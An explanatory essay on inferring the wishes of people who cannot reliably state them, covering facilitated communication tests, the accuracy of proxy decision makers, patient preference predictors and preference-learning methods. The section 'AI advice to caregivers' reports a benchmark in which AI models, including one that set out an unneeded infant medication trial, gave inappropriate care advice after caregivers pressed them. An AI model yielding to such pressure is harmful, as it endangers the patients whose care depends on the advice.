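In *facilitated communication*, a facilitator supports a disabled person as they type or point to letters. The facilitator may hold the person's hand or elbow, touch a shoulder, or only sit close by, according to *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication*, which defends the method. Facilitators originally aimed to withdraw this support as the person became more skilled. People who could not speak seemed to write fluent sentences with this support.

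In 1993 Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz tested who was choosing the letters in facilitated communication. According to *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, by Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, the researchers used a T-shaped screen to show the person and the facilitator either the same picture or different ones. The task was to type the name of the picture. In other trials the facilitator did not know what the picture was, or the person typed without help.

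The pairs correctly named the person's picture only when the facilitator had seen the same one. When the two pictures differed, any correct name they typed was for the facilitator's picture. For example, if the person had seen a key and the facilitator a cup, the pair might type "cup" but never "key".

Trials with different pictures are essential to this test. Suppose the facilitator chooses a share w of the typed names, the person chooses the rest, and each can name any picture they see. If both see the same picture, every name is correct whatever the value of w, so no number of these trials can show who is choosing the names. When the pictures differ, a share 1 − w of the names should match the person's picture. If the person chose 10% of the names, the chance that none would match their picture in 30 such trials would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

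The facilitators were probably acting in good faith. Saloviita and colleagues cite evidence that facilitators don't realize they are influencing the messages and are surprised by the test results. The usual explanation is the ideomotor effect, in which people make small movements without noticing, as when they push the pointer on a Ouija board.

Other researchers got the same result with blindfolds, with earphones, and by asking the person to pass on a message the facilitator had not heard. *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), a systematic review, treats authorship as the question on which the method "stands or falls". In *Systematic Review of Facilitated Communication 2014–2018 Finds No New Evidence*, Hemsley and Bryant (2018) covered 18 later studies and found none showing that the disabled person was the author. They also cite warnings about the method from at least 19 professional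 bodies.

### The dispute over letter boards

The argument is now mainly about newer methods, such as the rapid prompting method and Spelling to Communicate. The person points to letters on a board, which a helper often holds up, and the helper reads out and writes down the message. In March 2026 a division of Penguin Random House published a novel credited to a minimally speaking autistic man who points to letters on a board that his mother holds. The book reopened the dispute over who is the author of such texts.

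A helper who never touches the person can still influence the message by shifting the board slightly, looking towards the letter she expects, or deciding which letter a vague gesture was aimed at. Controlled evidence on facilitated communication is negative, but for methods without touch it is missing. *Systematic Reviews*, a list on a website run by critics, describes a review of the rapid prompting method that found no study good enough to include.

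Defenders argue that people who cannot speak may understand far more than they can show, and that assuming otherwise greatly harms them. The brain-scan studies of unresponsive patients show that this worry is reasonable. Defenders also point to people who began with a helper and later typed without anyone touching them. Some practitioners decline to run authorship tests because they consider the tests stigmatising.

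Supporters of facilitated writing draw their best recent evidence from writing style. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* found traces of both the disabled person's and the facilitator's style in facilitated writing, and describes the process as "co-creation". However, the paper acknowledges that its methods cannot show which of the two supplied the content. A facilitator might also unknowingly write differently for each person, as a novelist gives each character a voice. A carer therefore can't tell from style alone whether "I want to go home" is the person's own wish.

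The pairs in the 1993 experiment succeeded when both people saw the same picture, even though the screen and the researchers were the same as in the trials they failed, so test anxiety seems an unlikely reason for the failures. Anxiety would also lead to blanks or mistakes, and would not explain why a pair typed the name of a picture that only the facilitator had seen.

Fluent, consistent messages are no evidence of whose preferences they express. A facilitator who is sure that a woman likes tea will help her type "tea" every day. A second facilitator who gets the same answer adds little evidence if both have heard from her family that she likes tea. A test of whose preference is being typed has to use something that the woman knows and the facilitator doesn't.

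A carer could do this without making it feel like an examination. While the facilitator is out of the room, the carer lets the woman try two drinks, one in a red cup and one in a blue cup, and notes which she finishes. The facilitator then returns and supports her hand while she types the colour of the cup she would like again. If the carer assigns the colours at random each time, a facilitator who is guessing will match the finished drink about half the time, and will get ten out of ten in only about one of every thousand sets of ten trials. If the typed answers don't match the drinks she finished, she may still have clear preferences about drinks, and her carers can look for them with the direct procedures that need no typing.

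### How often relatives are right

Most US states direct doctors to a proxy, usually a relative, when a patient can no longer decide about treatment. These states ask the proxy for a *substituted judgment*, the decision the patient would have made. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviews 16 studies of how well proxies can do this. Researchers asked patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma with little hope of recovery, and then asked each patient's proxy to predict the answers.

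Across 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies and 19,526 paired answers, the proxies predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time. They were no more accurate if the patient had chosen them or if the two had already discussed the patient's wishes. Doctors did worse in several studies, according to a follow-up by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*.

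A percentage like this can make proxies look better informed than they are. Another study with the same main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, asked 200 patients whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Their proxies predicted correctly 96% of the time. But only five patients would have refused the drug, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. The proxies identified just one of the five who would have refused.

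The study therefore also reports *kappa*, which measures how much two people's answers agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the clot-dissolving drug, kappa was 0.18, and in another scenario it was −0.02.

Many proxies also seem to substitute their own preferences for the patient's. *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses’ End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?* (2007) found that people were wrong about their spouse's wishes 13% of the time in a scenario about cognitive impairment and 26% of the time in one about physical pain, and that they projected their own preferences onto the spouse. Marks and Arkes (2008), in *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, looked only at wrong predictions about seriously ill patients. Of 144 proxies who were wrong about resuscitation, 62.5% had predicted what they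 themselves wanted for the patient. Of 294 who were wrong about whether the patient would rather live longer or have less pain, 88.4% had done so.

The first of these figures is weak evidence of projection because there were only two possible answers, so many wrong predictions would match the proxy's own wishes by chance. The second is much harder to explain by chance, but it could partly reflect influence in the other direction. A wife who mistakenly believes her husband wants to live as long as possible may come to want that for him too.

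Projection can look like knowledge because couples often want the same things. Suppose that spouses agree about treatment 70% of the time, and that a wife knows her husband's wishes in 30% of cases and otherwise gives her own. She will be right in 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79% of cases overall, but in only 30% of those where they disagree. Cases where they agree, like the trials in which both people saw the same picture, don't show whether her answer comes from him. Researchers have to look at the cases where they differ to measure how often it does.

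Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, collected studies in which proxies' accuracy ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. In one study of 60 patient-proxy pairs, accuracy averaged 39%, and was only 51% even for questions about the patient's current state of health.

Some proxies may predict wrongly because they don't understand the illness. In a 14-pair experiment in the same collection, every proxy who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. Talking beforehand may also help more than the 2006 review suggests. One study of 300 pairs found that the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had discussed end-of-life care in detail with the proxy. But people who have such talks may already be closer, and a later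 study of 2,750 couples found no benefit.

Proxies are usually confident that they know the other person's preferences. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, compared what 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over thought their partners wanted at the end of life with what the partners said. More than 80% thought they knew these wishes "rather" or "very" well. Depending on the question, 35% to 81% of their answers were correct. The more confident people were more often right, so a proxy's confidence is some evidence of accuracy, but it is a poor substitute for checking.

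Relatives are better at knowing what matters to a person than how much it matters. Meier and colleagues asked people to predict their partner's answers to 11 questions about priorities, such as being free of pain or not dying alone. On average, people correctly predicted whether the partner considered the item important for 8.6 questions, but chose the partner's exact answer on a four-point scale for only 5.1. Clayton and colleagues cite a study of 267 pairs in which relatives of people with cognitive impairment generally knew which values were important to the patient, but underrated the importance of 16 out of 24. If a woman badly wants to bathe alone, her daughter may report the wish but make it sound too weak to justify the extra risk.

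### Predicting wishes from data

A computer model can also serve as a proxy. In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues tested a simple rule, which predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that they will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate, and that they don't want it otherwise. The rule uses no information about the individual, yet it was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for the patients' proxies in the same scenarios.

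The proxies beat their usual 68% because these scenarios were easier than most. Although the rule and the relatives tied, they may have been right about different patients. By design, the rule is wrong about anyone who would want to be kept alive in a permanent coma, and a relative might know that about them.

Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their background, health, values and treatment wishes. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which wishes, then use a patient's characteristics to estimate the probability that they would want a given treatment.

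Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first patient preference predictor to use machine learning. They trained it on survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One version used demographic data, another used information that hospitals are likely to have on record, and a third added more detail about the person's own preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was 70.6% accurate.

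That is a modest gain over ignoring the individual. Meier and colleagues drew their sample from the same Swiss survey, and 63.3% of those sampled wanted resuscitation. If the proportion was similar among the 1,811, a program that always answered "yes" would have been correct about 63% of the time. Overall accuracy doesn't show how often the predictor identified the minority who would refuse.

Some critics object to using population data even if the predictions are accurate. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that decisions should reflect the patient's own values, not the wishes of people of the same age, race or income. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed to answer this objection with a language model trained further on material about the individual, which could include emails,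 social media posts, health records and answers to questionnaires.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply to their critics' objections, including that language models give different answers when someone rewords a question. They agree that this is a problem, but point out that wording also sways people, and that only experiments can show whether models or people are more reliable. They had not yet finished testing their own prototype.

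A second objection, which Starke also raised, is that the model may fall back on views common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues call this a technical problem, since developers can adjust how strongly the personal material affects the model. The problem resembles that of proxies who project their own wishes onto the patient. If a patient's wishes are ordinary, a model that has learned nothing from her emails may give the same answer as one that has learned a lot. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to test the model on people whose wishes are unusual for someone like them.

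Critics also doubt that a model can understand a person's reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that it may be enough to know what the patient wanted, and that a model can supply reasons for people to judge. In their example, the model cites an email that a man called John wrote after a friend's father had a stroke, saying he would never want to be kept alive in that state. The citation is useful because John's family can look up the email, but it doesn't show that the email led to the prediction, since language models can produce a plausible reason for almost any answer.

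Social media posts may show a version of someone meant for an audience. Earp and colleagues accept this, but note that people also try to make a good impression when they discuss their future care with their families. To protect privacy, Earp and colleagues would ask people for permission while they are well, and run the model on a local computer so that nobody has to send personal data elsewhere.

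It is harder to establish that any prediction is right. An unconscious patient can't confirm it, and someone who recovers may have changed their mind. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on people who can still answer, including some who are about to lose the ability to decide. Researchers already test human proxies this way, and both tests have the same weakness, because an answer about an imagined coma or dementia may not match what the person would want when it happens.

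Earp and colleagues argue that a predictor only as accurate as relatives would still help patients who have none, and might relieve families of some of the burden of deciding. They are replying to critics who think a predictor would have to be far more accurate than relatives to justify its cost. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced proxies supported the idea. The other five said they wouldn't use a predictor because they decided according to the patient's best interests. Many interviewees wanted the proxy to keep the final say, and some feared that hospitals would use predictors to refuse expensive care.

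A personalised predictor learns from data from when the person was well. Earp and colleagues intend this, because they want to predict the wishes patients held when they were last autonomous. This excludes the person's later mistakes but also any real change in their values, as does giving most weight to choices made before a decline. If Dorothy had once often praised drawing in her letters, a model trained on them would predict that she wanted the drawing pad she left unused.

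Earp and colleagues recommend also asking patients about their present wishes, which may be clues to their earlier ones or deserve weight in their own right. Researchers have so far tested predictors on treatments such as resuscitation, so a carer can learn little from the results about whether a predictor could correctly identify how a resident would like to spend the afternoon.

### AI advice to caregivers

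When families ask a general AI model what to do for a relative, the model has only their account of what the relative wants. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tests how far such models follow the person asking. Its benchmark, published that October, contains 450 cases drawn from clinical guidelines and reference works, divided equally among older adults, children and animals. Each case has a recommended course of care and an inferior one.

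A language model played the caregiver in conversations of up to five exchanges, and another judged the advice. The caregiver asked neutral questions in some conversations and kept requesting the inferior option in others. The facts about the patient stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the caregiver's wishes, just as the different pictures isolated the facilitator's influence. The table covers only cases in which the advising model's first answer to the neutral question was appropriate, and shows how often it went on to give inappropriate advice.

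| Model | Caregiver asks neutrally | Caregiver requests the inferior option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Most models resisted the first request but complied later. Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7.1% of cases at first and in 42.0% after one more message. In one conversation, a parent wanted acid-suppressing medicine for a healthy baby who often spat up milk. The model advised against it. When the parent said that medicine was the only manageable option, the model set out a plan for a two-week trial, even though the baby's symptoms had not changed.

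Mishra and colleagues then took 112 cases about older adults and had either the patient or the patient's adult child make the same request. By the fifth exchange, the request had raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 35.4 percentage points when the patient made it and 33.4 points when the child did. This difference is well within chance variation.

On average, the models gave way about equally to a patient who asked for a less effective treatment and to her son when he asked for the same treatment. This is the most worrying result for anyone trying to learn what the patient wants, because her son's request is at best indirect evidence of her wishes. When the patient asks for the treatment herself, she may be making a choice about her own life, which an adviser has some reason to respect.

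The models also seldom tried to find out what the older patient wanted. In neutral conversations with a caregiver, they asked about the patient's preferences, or suggested checking them, in 2.4% of the responses examined. This rose to 14.1% when the caregiver pressed for the inferior option. Asking did not reliably accompany better advice. It happened in 12.6% of the responses in which a model first gave inappropriate advice and in 17.5% of the final responses in conversations where the advice stayed appropriate, a difference that could be due to chance.

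The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations about older adults and children. In the part of this sample that allowed a direct comparison, the caregiver's request raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 20.0 and 16.7 percentage points in the trainees' ratings, compared with 46.7 points in the automatic judge's ratings. The simulated caregivers never dropped their request, so the rates don't show how often real families receive bad advice.

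An added instruction helped somewhat. It described the patient as the main beneficiary and told the model to explain what was wrong with an inappropriate request and offer alternatives. When the caregiver requested the inferior option, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of inappropriate advice fell from 64.8% to 48.4%, but the changes for GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3 8B were small enough to be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues tried the instruction only on cases about children, and it did not tell the model to ask what the patient wanted.

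## What further evidence can and cannot settle

A patient's choices reveal only the product β(uA − uB), where β is her rationality and uA − uB is how much she prefers A to B. When neither her choices nor the people who speak for her show what she wants, her carers can look for separate evidence of β. If they could measure it, they could divide the product by β and recover her preference.

### Pursuing a known goal

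Ghosal and colleagues measure β by *calibration*. They give a person a known goal, observe her feedback, and pick the β that makes that feedback most probable. Because they chose the goal, β is the only unknown. In their simulations, they used five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions to estimate β before trying to learn the unknown one.

A carer could estimate a woman's β by asking her to collect as many counters as possible, then offering her 20 pairs of cups in which one cup always holds one more counter than the other. If the woman takes the fuller cup 18 times, the best-fitting β is ln(18/2) = 2.2. But 20 choices give only a rough estimate. Someone with a β of 1 would score 18 or more about 6% of the time, and someone with a β of 3.5 would score 18 or less about 12% of the time.

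Calibration could have helped the man whose carers brought him tea when he would have preferred company. Dividing his morning log-odds for tea, 2, by his morning β of 2, and his afternoon log-odds for company, 0.75, by his afternoon β of 0.5, gives the correct values of 1 for tea and 1.5 for company. If the carers had calibrated only at breakfast, they would have divided both by 2 and still concluded that company was worth 0.375. They therefore need to recalibrate whenever his state changes, which means every session for someone whose alertness comes and goes within a day.

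It also matters whether β carries over from the practice goal to the real one. The gains in Ghosal and colleagues' study of seven real users depended on this, since each user pursued five known goals and the researchers used four to estimate β for the fifth. In simulations, the fitted β was nearly the same for every goal when the person was short-sighted, but varied much more when she overrated her chances. Even a steady β was sometimes not enough to identify the reward function. For an extremely short-sighted person, the Boltzmann model fitted the behaviour almost perfectly, but about equally well under every candidate reward function.

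None of this shows that calibration works for someone with an impairment. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes one can "incept" a goal into a person's head. A woman who forgets halfway through the calibration task that she is collecting counters will get a low β, even though she may choose her drinks well.

A calibration task could also err in the opposite direction and make a patient with ventromedial damage look too reliable, because it may exercise an ability that the injury has spared. Such patients judged the length of lines about as well as anyone else but were less consistent when choosing between things they liked. Counting counters is more like judging lines than making such choices.

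Calibration also cannot distinguish unreliability from a general loss of interest. Suppose everything matters a quarter as much to a man as it used to, including counters and pleasing his carer. He now collects counters carelessly, so his fitted β falls from 2 to 0.5. His log-odds for tea have also fallen from 2 to 0.5, so dividing them by β gives tea a value of 1, as before. His carers would wrongly conclude that he enjoys tea as much as ever and has only become less reliable.

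A goal the person already has, such as getting a drink when thirsty, avoids some of these problems because nobody has to explain it to him. He may still be less reliable about harder choices.

### How long a choice takes

Response times can show how a choice came about. In the *drift-diffusion model*, a person choosing between tea and coffee builds up evidence from moment to moment. Her running total starts at zero and drifts towards tea at a rate v, the strength of her preference, while random noise of size s pushes it about. She takes tea when the total reaches a and coffee when it reaches −a. The threshold a represents her caution, because a higher one makes her wait for more evidence. The model gives

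P(tea) = 1/(1 + exp(−2av/s²))

average time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²).

The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1. If v is the difference in value, the first line is the Boltzmann formula with β = 2a/s². A person's β can therefore fall because she has become hasty or because her evidence has become noisier.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses response times to help an AI system infer a new person's preferences from a few examples, without retraining. It sets a to 1/2 and s to 1. If a choice of tea scores 1 and a choice of coffee scores −1, the average score is tanh(v/2) and the average time is tanh(v/2)/(2v). The average score divided by twice the average time is exactly v.

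A simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, provably cannot adapt to every new person from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. It averages the choices and applies one fixed linear rule to the result, but the average does not rise in a straight line with the strength of preference. As v, the strength of a preference for tea, goes from 0 to 2, the share of choices for tea rises from 50% to 88%, but as v goes from 2 to 4, the share rises only to 98%. Dividing the average by decision time makes the relationship linear, which lets the same network infer anyone's preferences correctly.

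The theorem covers only a simplified network, though Sun and colleagues present the result as a fundamental limit on what an AI system can learn from choices in context. An observer who knows the formula can also make the relationship linear without response times, by taking log-odds. Their experiments suggest, however, that larger networks have the same weakness. GPT-2, an early language model, correctly predicted 92.5% of simulated choices for the kinds of people it had trained on, but 69.4% for a new kind. With response times, the figures were 90.5% and 87.5%.

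The gain was smaller with real people. In a data set from 42 participants, each choice was between two pairs of foods, and the participant received one food at random from the chosen pair. After 16 example choices, GPT-2 predicted 63.1% of an unfamiliar group's choices without times and 70.5% with them. After four examples, including times raised the figure from 58.1% to 60.5%.

Decision times cannot separate everything that β combines, because choices and times give the observer two numbers and the model has three unknowns. A woman with a threshold of 1, a preference strength of 0.25 and noise of 1 chooses tea 62% of the time and takes 0.98 units of time on average to decide. So does a woman with a threshold of 2, a preference strength of 0.5 and noise of 2. All three quantities are twice as large for the second woman, so she reaches her threshold at the same moments.

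The table applies this to the man who accepts company 95% of the time when alert and 68% of the time when tired.

| What tiredness changes | Threshold a | Preference v | Noise s | Says yes | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (he is alert) | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 95% | 0.60 |
| He decides hastily | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1 | 68% | 0.06 |
| Company is worth less to him | 1 | 0.375 | 1 | 68% | 0.96 |
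| His evidence is noisier | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 68% | 0.24 |
| Company is worth less and he is hastier | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 68% | 0.24 |

If his carers knew that only one thing had changed, they could identify it from the average time he takes. Haste alone makes him ten times as quick, while a weaker preference alone slows him down. But noisier evidence cannot be distinguished from a weaker preference combined with more haste. To choose between the last two rows, his carers have to assume his caution is the same as in the morning, but tiredness might well change it.

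Researchers usually deal with this by fixing one of the three quantities as the unit. Sun and colleagues give everyone the same threshold and noise, so if a person becomes twice as cautious, she will seem, in their calculation, to care half as much about everything. Yu and colleagues found that patients with ventromedial damage had noisier evidence than healthy people, but that finding also depends on what their model held fixed.

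Slow movement adds another error, because the measured response time includes the time to reach, press or speak as well as the time to decide. Sun and colleagues' model has no term for movement. Suppose a man's true preference strength is 1. He decides in 0.23 units of time on average, and dividing his average score of 0.46 by twice that time gives 1. If his hand takes another 0.5 units to reach the cup, the same calculation gives 0.32. When the delay is the same for every question, his ranking stays correct and only the gaps shrink. If he answers about tea by speaking and about company by pressing a stiff switch, the observer will underrate company.

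A carer could estimate the delay by asking him to press the switch whenever a light comes on, and then subtract it. The estimate would be poor for someone with dementia with Lewy bodies, whose reaction times vary a great deal from moment to moment. The calculation also needs averages. Sun and colleagues' proof takes them across many people who share the same values, but a patient's carers would have to ask her the same question many times. If she takes the left-hand cup out of habit, she will be quick and consistent, and the model will infer a strong preference.

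### Describing the mistake

An observer who has some idea of what is going wrong can build it into the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of something d days away by 1 + kd. If k = 1, she prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44 to her now) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23). When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

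In the main example, a woman sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. If she knows the neighbourhood, the model infers either that she acts very randomly or that she values the café more, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts when she is near them. In another test, someone eats doughnuts on two occasions and reaches the café once, by a long detour that avoids the shop. The model gives a 59% probability that this person prefers the café. A model that leaves out temptation infers a preference for doughnuts and attributes the detour to chance.

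Evans and colleagues checked these inferences against people's judgments. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54% thought she preferred the café. They count this as agreement with the model, but the margin of error is seven points, so the result is hard to distinguish from an even split. Even clear agreement would not establish what she wants, since the model and the human judges could share the same mistaken assumption.

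Another of their experiments is more useful to a carer. They asked 31 people to explain the first walk without telling them what the woman knew. The most common explanations were that she had not known about a nearer branch of the doughnut shop, or that she liked the second branch better. Temptation was the third most common, and the model also ranked these three explanations highest. The experiment did not settle which was right, but each can be tested in a different way. Somebody could tell her about the nearer branch and see whether she changes her route, much as the researchers told Dorothy that nothing on the table was for sale.

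An explicit model can only account for the mistakes its designers included. Suppose a woman sets out for the garden, forgets where she is going, and sits down in the lounge. A system whose model includes temptation but not forgetting might infer that the lounge tempts her.

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, models temptation as a conflict between a fast, automatic system and a slow, deliberate one. Suppose a person's fast system values a doughnut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, while her slow system values them at −1 and 1. Overriding the fast system subtracts ψ from the value of her choice, so she chooses kale only if 1 − ψ is at least −1, which means ψ can be at most 2. If she orders today for tomorrow, the fast system discounts the doughnut more steeply than the slow system does. With the discount factors in Peysakhovich's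 simulation, 0.6 for the fast system and 0.99 for the slow one, she chooses kale for any ψ up to 3.3. Someone with a ψ of 3 therefore eats a doughnut today and orders kale for tomorrow.

Even with plenty of data and the correct discount rates, standard inverse reinforcement learning produced the result that such a person likes doughnuts. A helper who relied on this result would give her a doughnut rather than nothing, leaving her worse off by the slow system's preferences. The corrected method recovers both systems' preferences. Treating the slow system's preferences as her true values is a normative assumption, as Peysakhovich says.

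Carers can try asking residents to choose meals the day before, as many care homes already do. If a resident orders fish and then asks for the pudding she can see, she may be giving in to temptation. If she has dementia, she may also have forgotten the order, or never have understood that it was for the next day.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, deal with people's mistaken beliefs about how the world responds to their actions. They first watch a person pursue known goals and look for beliefs that would make sense of her actions. They then keep those beliefs fixed and infer her goals in new tasks.

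Knowing only one of a person's goals is not enough to infer what he believes about the effects of his actions. Suppose a man keeps steering his powered wheelchair into the door frame on his way to the garden. If his carers have only seen him head for the garden, they could explain any steering by supposing he believes that every joystick movement leads there. That explanation fails once they have also watched him head for the dining room and the lift, while a belief that the chair turns more sharply than it does may fit his steering on all three routes. In simulations, Reddy and colleagues found that the inferred beliefs became more accurate as the number of known tasks grew. A rival method that inferred beliefs and rewards together did much worse.

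Another test of the idea involved 12 people playing Lunar Lander, with nine possible landing sites as the known goals. The players acted as though the game ran more slowly than it did. A program then worked out where each player expected a command to take the spacecraft, and issued the command that would really take it there. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

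This is good evidence that the program correctly inferred what the players were trying to do. It is weaker evidence about their beliefs, because someone who knows the true speed but reacts slowly might play in the same way. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know how something works and still plan with a simpler version. The distinction hardly matters for steering a wheelchair, but it does matter if carers plan to correct the belief, since explaining the controls again won't help a man whose hands are slow. The method also assumes that beliefs stay the same, which Reddy and colleagues consider reasonable for people who have practised. That assumption may fail for someone whose memory is failing and who may relearn the chair every morning.

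### Learning from people with known wishes

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to infer reward functions directly from behaviour, without a model of the planner. The network learns from many examples of behaviour, each paired with the reward function behind it. Shah and colleagues had used similar data to learn the planner first. On their grid tasks, the direct method did at least as well for every type of simulated person, with about 5,000 training pairs.

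Because the network doesn't need a theory of why people act as they do, it can learn from behaviour that isn't an attempt to reach the goal. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it somewhere. The only clue to the destination was a gesture: the arm reached towards the place without touching the object. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards, while methods that imitate the observed behaviour made no progress.

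The network also handled arms that consistently reached for the wrong place, such as the mirror image of the correct one, by learning that the target was on the other side. A patient who says "yes" for "no" poses the same problem, and known examples solve it in the same way.

Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, with enough data and a good enough network, the inferred rewards approach the best estimate that the behaviour allows. The proof assumes that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples. Suppose a woman says the opposite of what she means 70% of the time while she is ill. A network trained on her answers will learn to reverse them, and will be right 70% of the time. If she recovers and says the opposite only 10% of the time, the network will still reverse her answers and be wrong 90% of the time. Her answers to new questions would not reveal this error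 unless somebody already knew what she wanted.

The method also needs a great deal of data. In most of the robot tests, the network had 1,280 tasks, with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 known rewards for each. With demonstrations that circled around the wrong place, it scored 0.78 on the pick-and-place task, but only 0.02 when it had 80 tasks with 100 known rewards for each. Reaching for a target was easier, and the network scored 0.50 on it with the smaller data set.

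A simulator can supply thousands of rewards, but carers might be sure of only a few dozen of a patient's wishes. They could pool examples from many patients, but the network would then learn what a gesture usually means and misread patients who mean something else by it.

### Weighting each answer separately

Another approach is to let β vary from one answer to the next. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* uses a language model as a judge. The judge estimates the probability D that a bias influenced an answer, and the system sets

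β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

The threshold θ sets how likely bias must be before β falls sharply, and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, an answer with a 20% chance of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.018.

The training data consisted of questions that people tend to get wrong. For example, many people think that a woman described as a committed activist is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger data set, which has about 29,000 cases, a model trained on these ratings with a fixed β answered correctly less than 2% of the time. With the variable β, it answered correctly 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before this training.

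Lowering β recovers an answer that three quarters of the ratings opposed because the judge considers which answer each rater chose when setting β. Suppose three ratings favour the biased answer and one favours the correct one. If β is 1 for all four, the best-fitting rewards favour the biased answer by 1.1. If β is 0.018 for the first three and 0.95 for the last, they favour the correct answer by about 3.7, so the judge's assessment in effect overrides the majority of the ratings.

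The results depend on how reliably the judge detects each kind of bias. The trained model improved by over 80 percentage points on the 21 kinds that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point on the four that it detected less than 55% of the time.

This is reasonable for questions with a correct answer. The paper acknowledges a risk of paternalism, and defends the method by saying that it applies only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. Nobody has a similar standard for whether a woman should want to go to an exercise class. If she refuses three times out of four, and a judge attributes each refusal to apathy, the system will conclude that she wants to go. Further refusals will hardly change that conclusion, because each gets the same low weight.

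If carers decide how much weight a person's answer deserves after hearing it, they can discount any answer they disagree with. They can avoid this by deciding beforehand, for example with a short attention test at the start of the session. The test result would set β, the person's assumed level of rationality, to the same value whether the answer was yes or no.

### Acting before the question is settled

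A carer often has to decide before any of this evidence is available. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes keeping every reward function that fits the evidence and choosing the action whose worst result across them is least bad. The size of that worst result also shows how much the remaining ambiguity matters for the decision.

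In one example, a program has to estimate how much a simulated person prefers one way of driving along a road to another. Six pieces of evidence leave possible answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The program guesses the midpoint, 0.2, so it cannot be wrong by more than 0.82. If it had picked an arbitrary reward function that fits the evidence, as most methods do, it could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. The true answer was 0.39. Because the range includes zero, the evidence does not settle which way of driving the person prefers. The program can detect this because its worst-case error of 0.82 is larger than its estimate of 0.2.

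Suppose it is Sunday and the man's carers can offer him tea or company. Tea is worth 1 to him either way. Company is worth 1.5 if tiredness makes his choices unreliable, but 0.375 if tiredness makes him want company less, and the carers don't yet know which is true. If they bring tea, he loses 0.5 in the first case, compared with the better option, and nothing in the second. If they offer company, he loses nothing in the first case and 0.625 in the second. Tea has the smaller worst-case loss if they must pick one. Over many Sundays, they can reduce his average loss to 0.28 in either case by bringing tea on five out of nine and offering company on the other four.

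These figures assume that tea is worth 1 to him in both cases. If the carers counted everything double in the second case, they would offer company on only two Sundays in seven under the same method. Lazzati and Metelli handle this by requiring all rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Their guarantee also fails if the carers have ruled out the true reward function. If the carers instead keep every reward function that some planner could explain, every option has an equally bad worst case.

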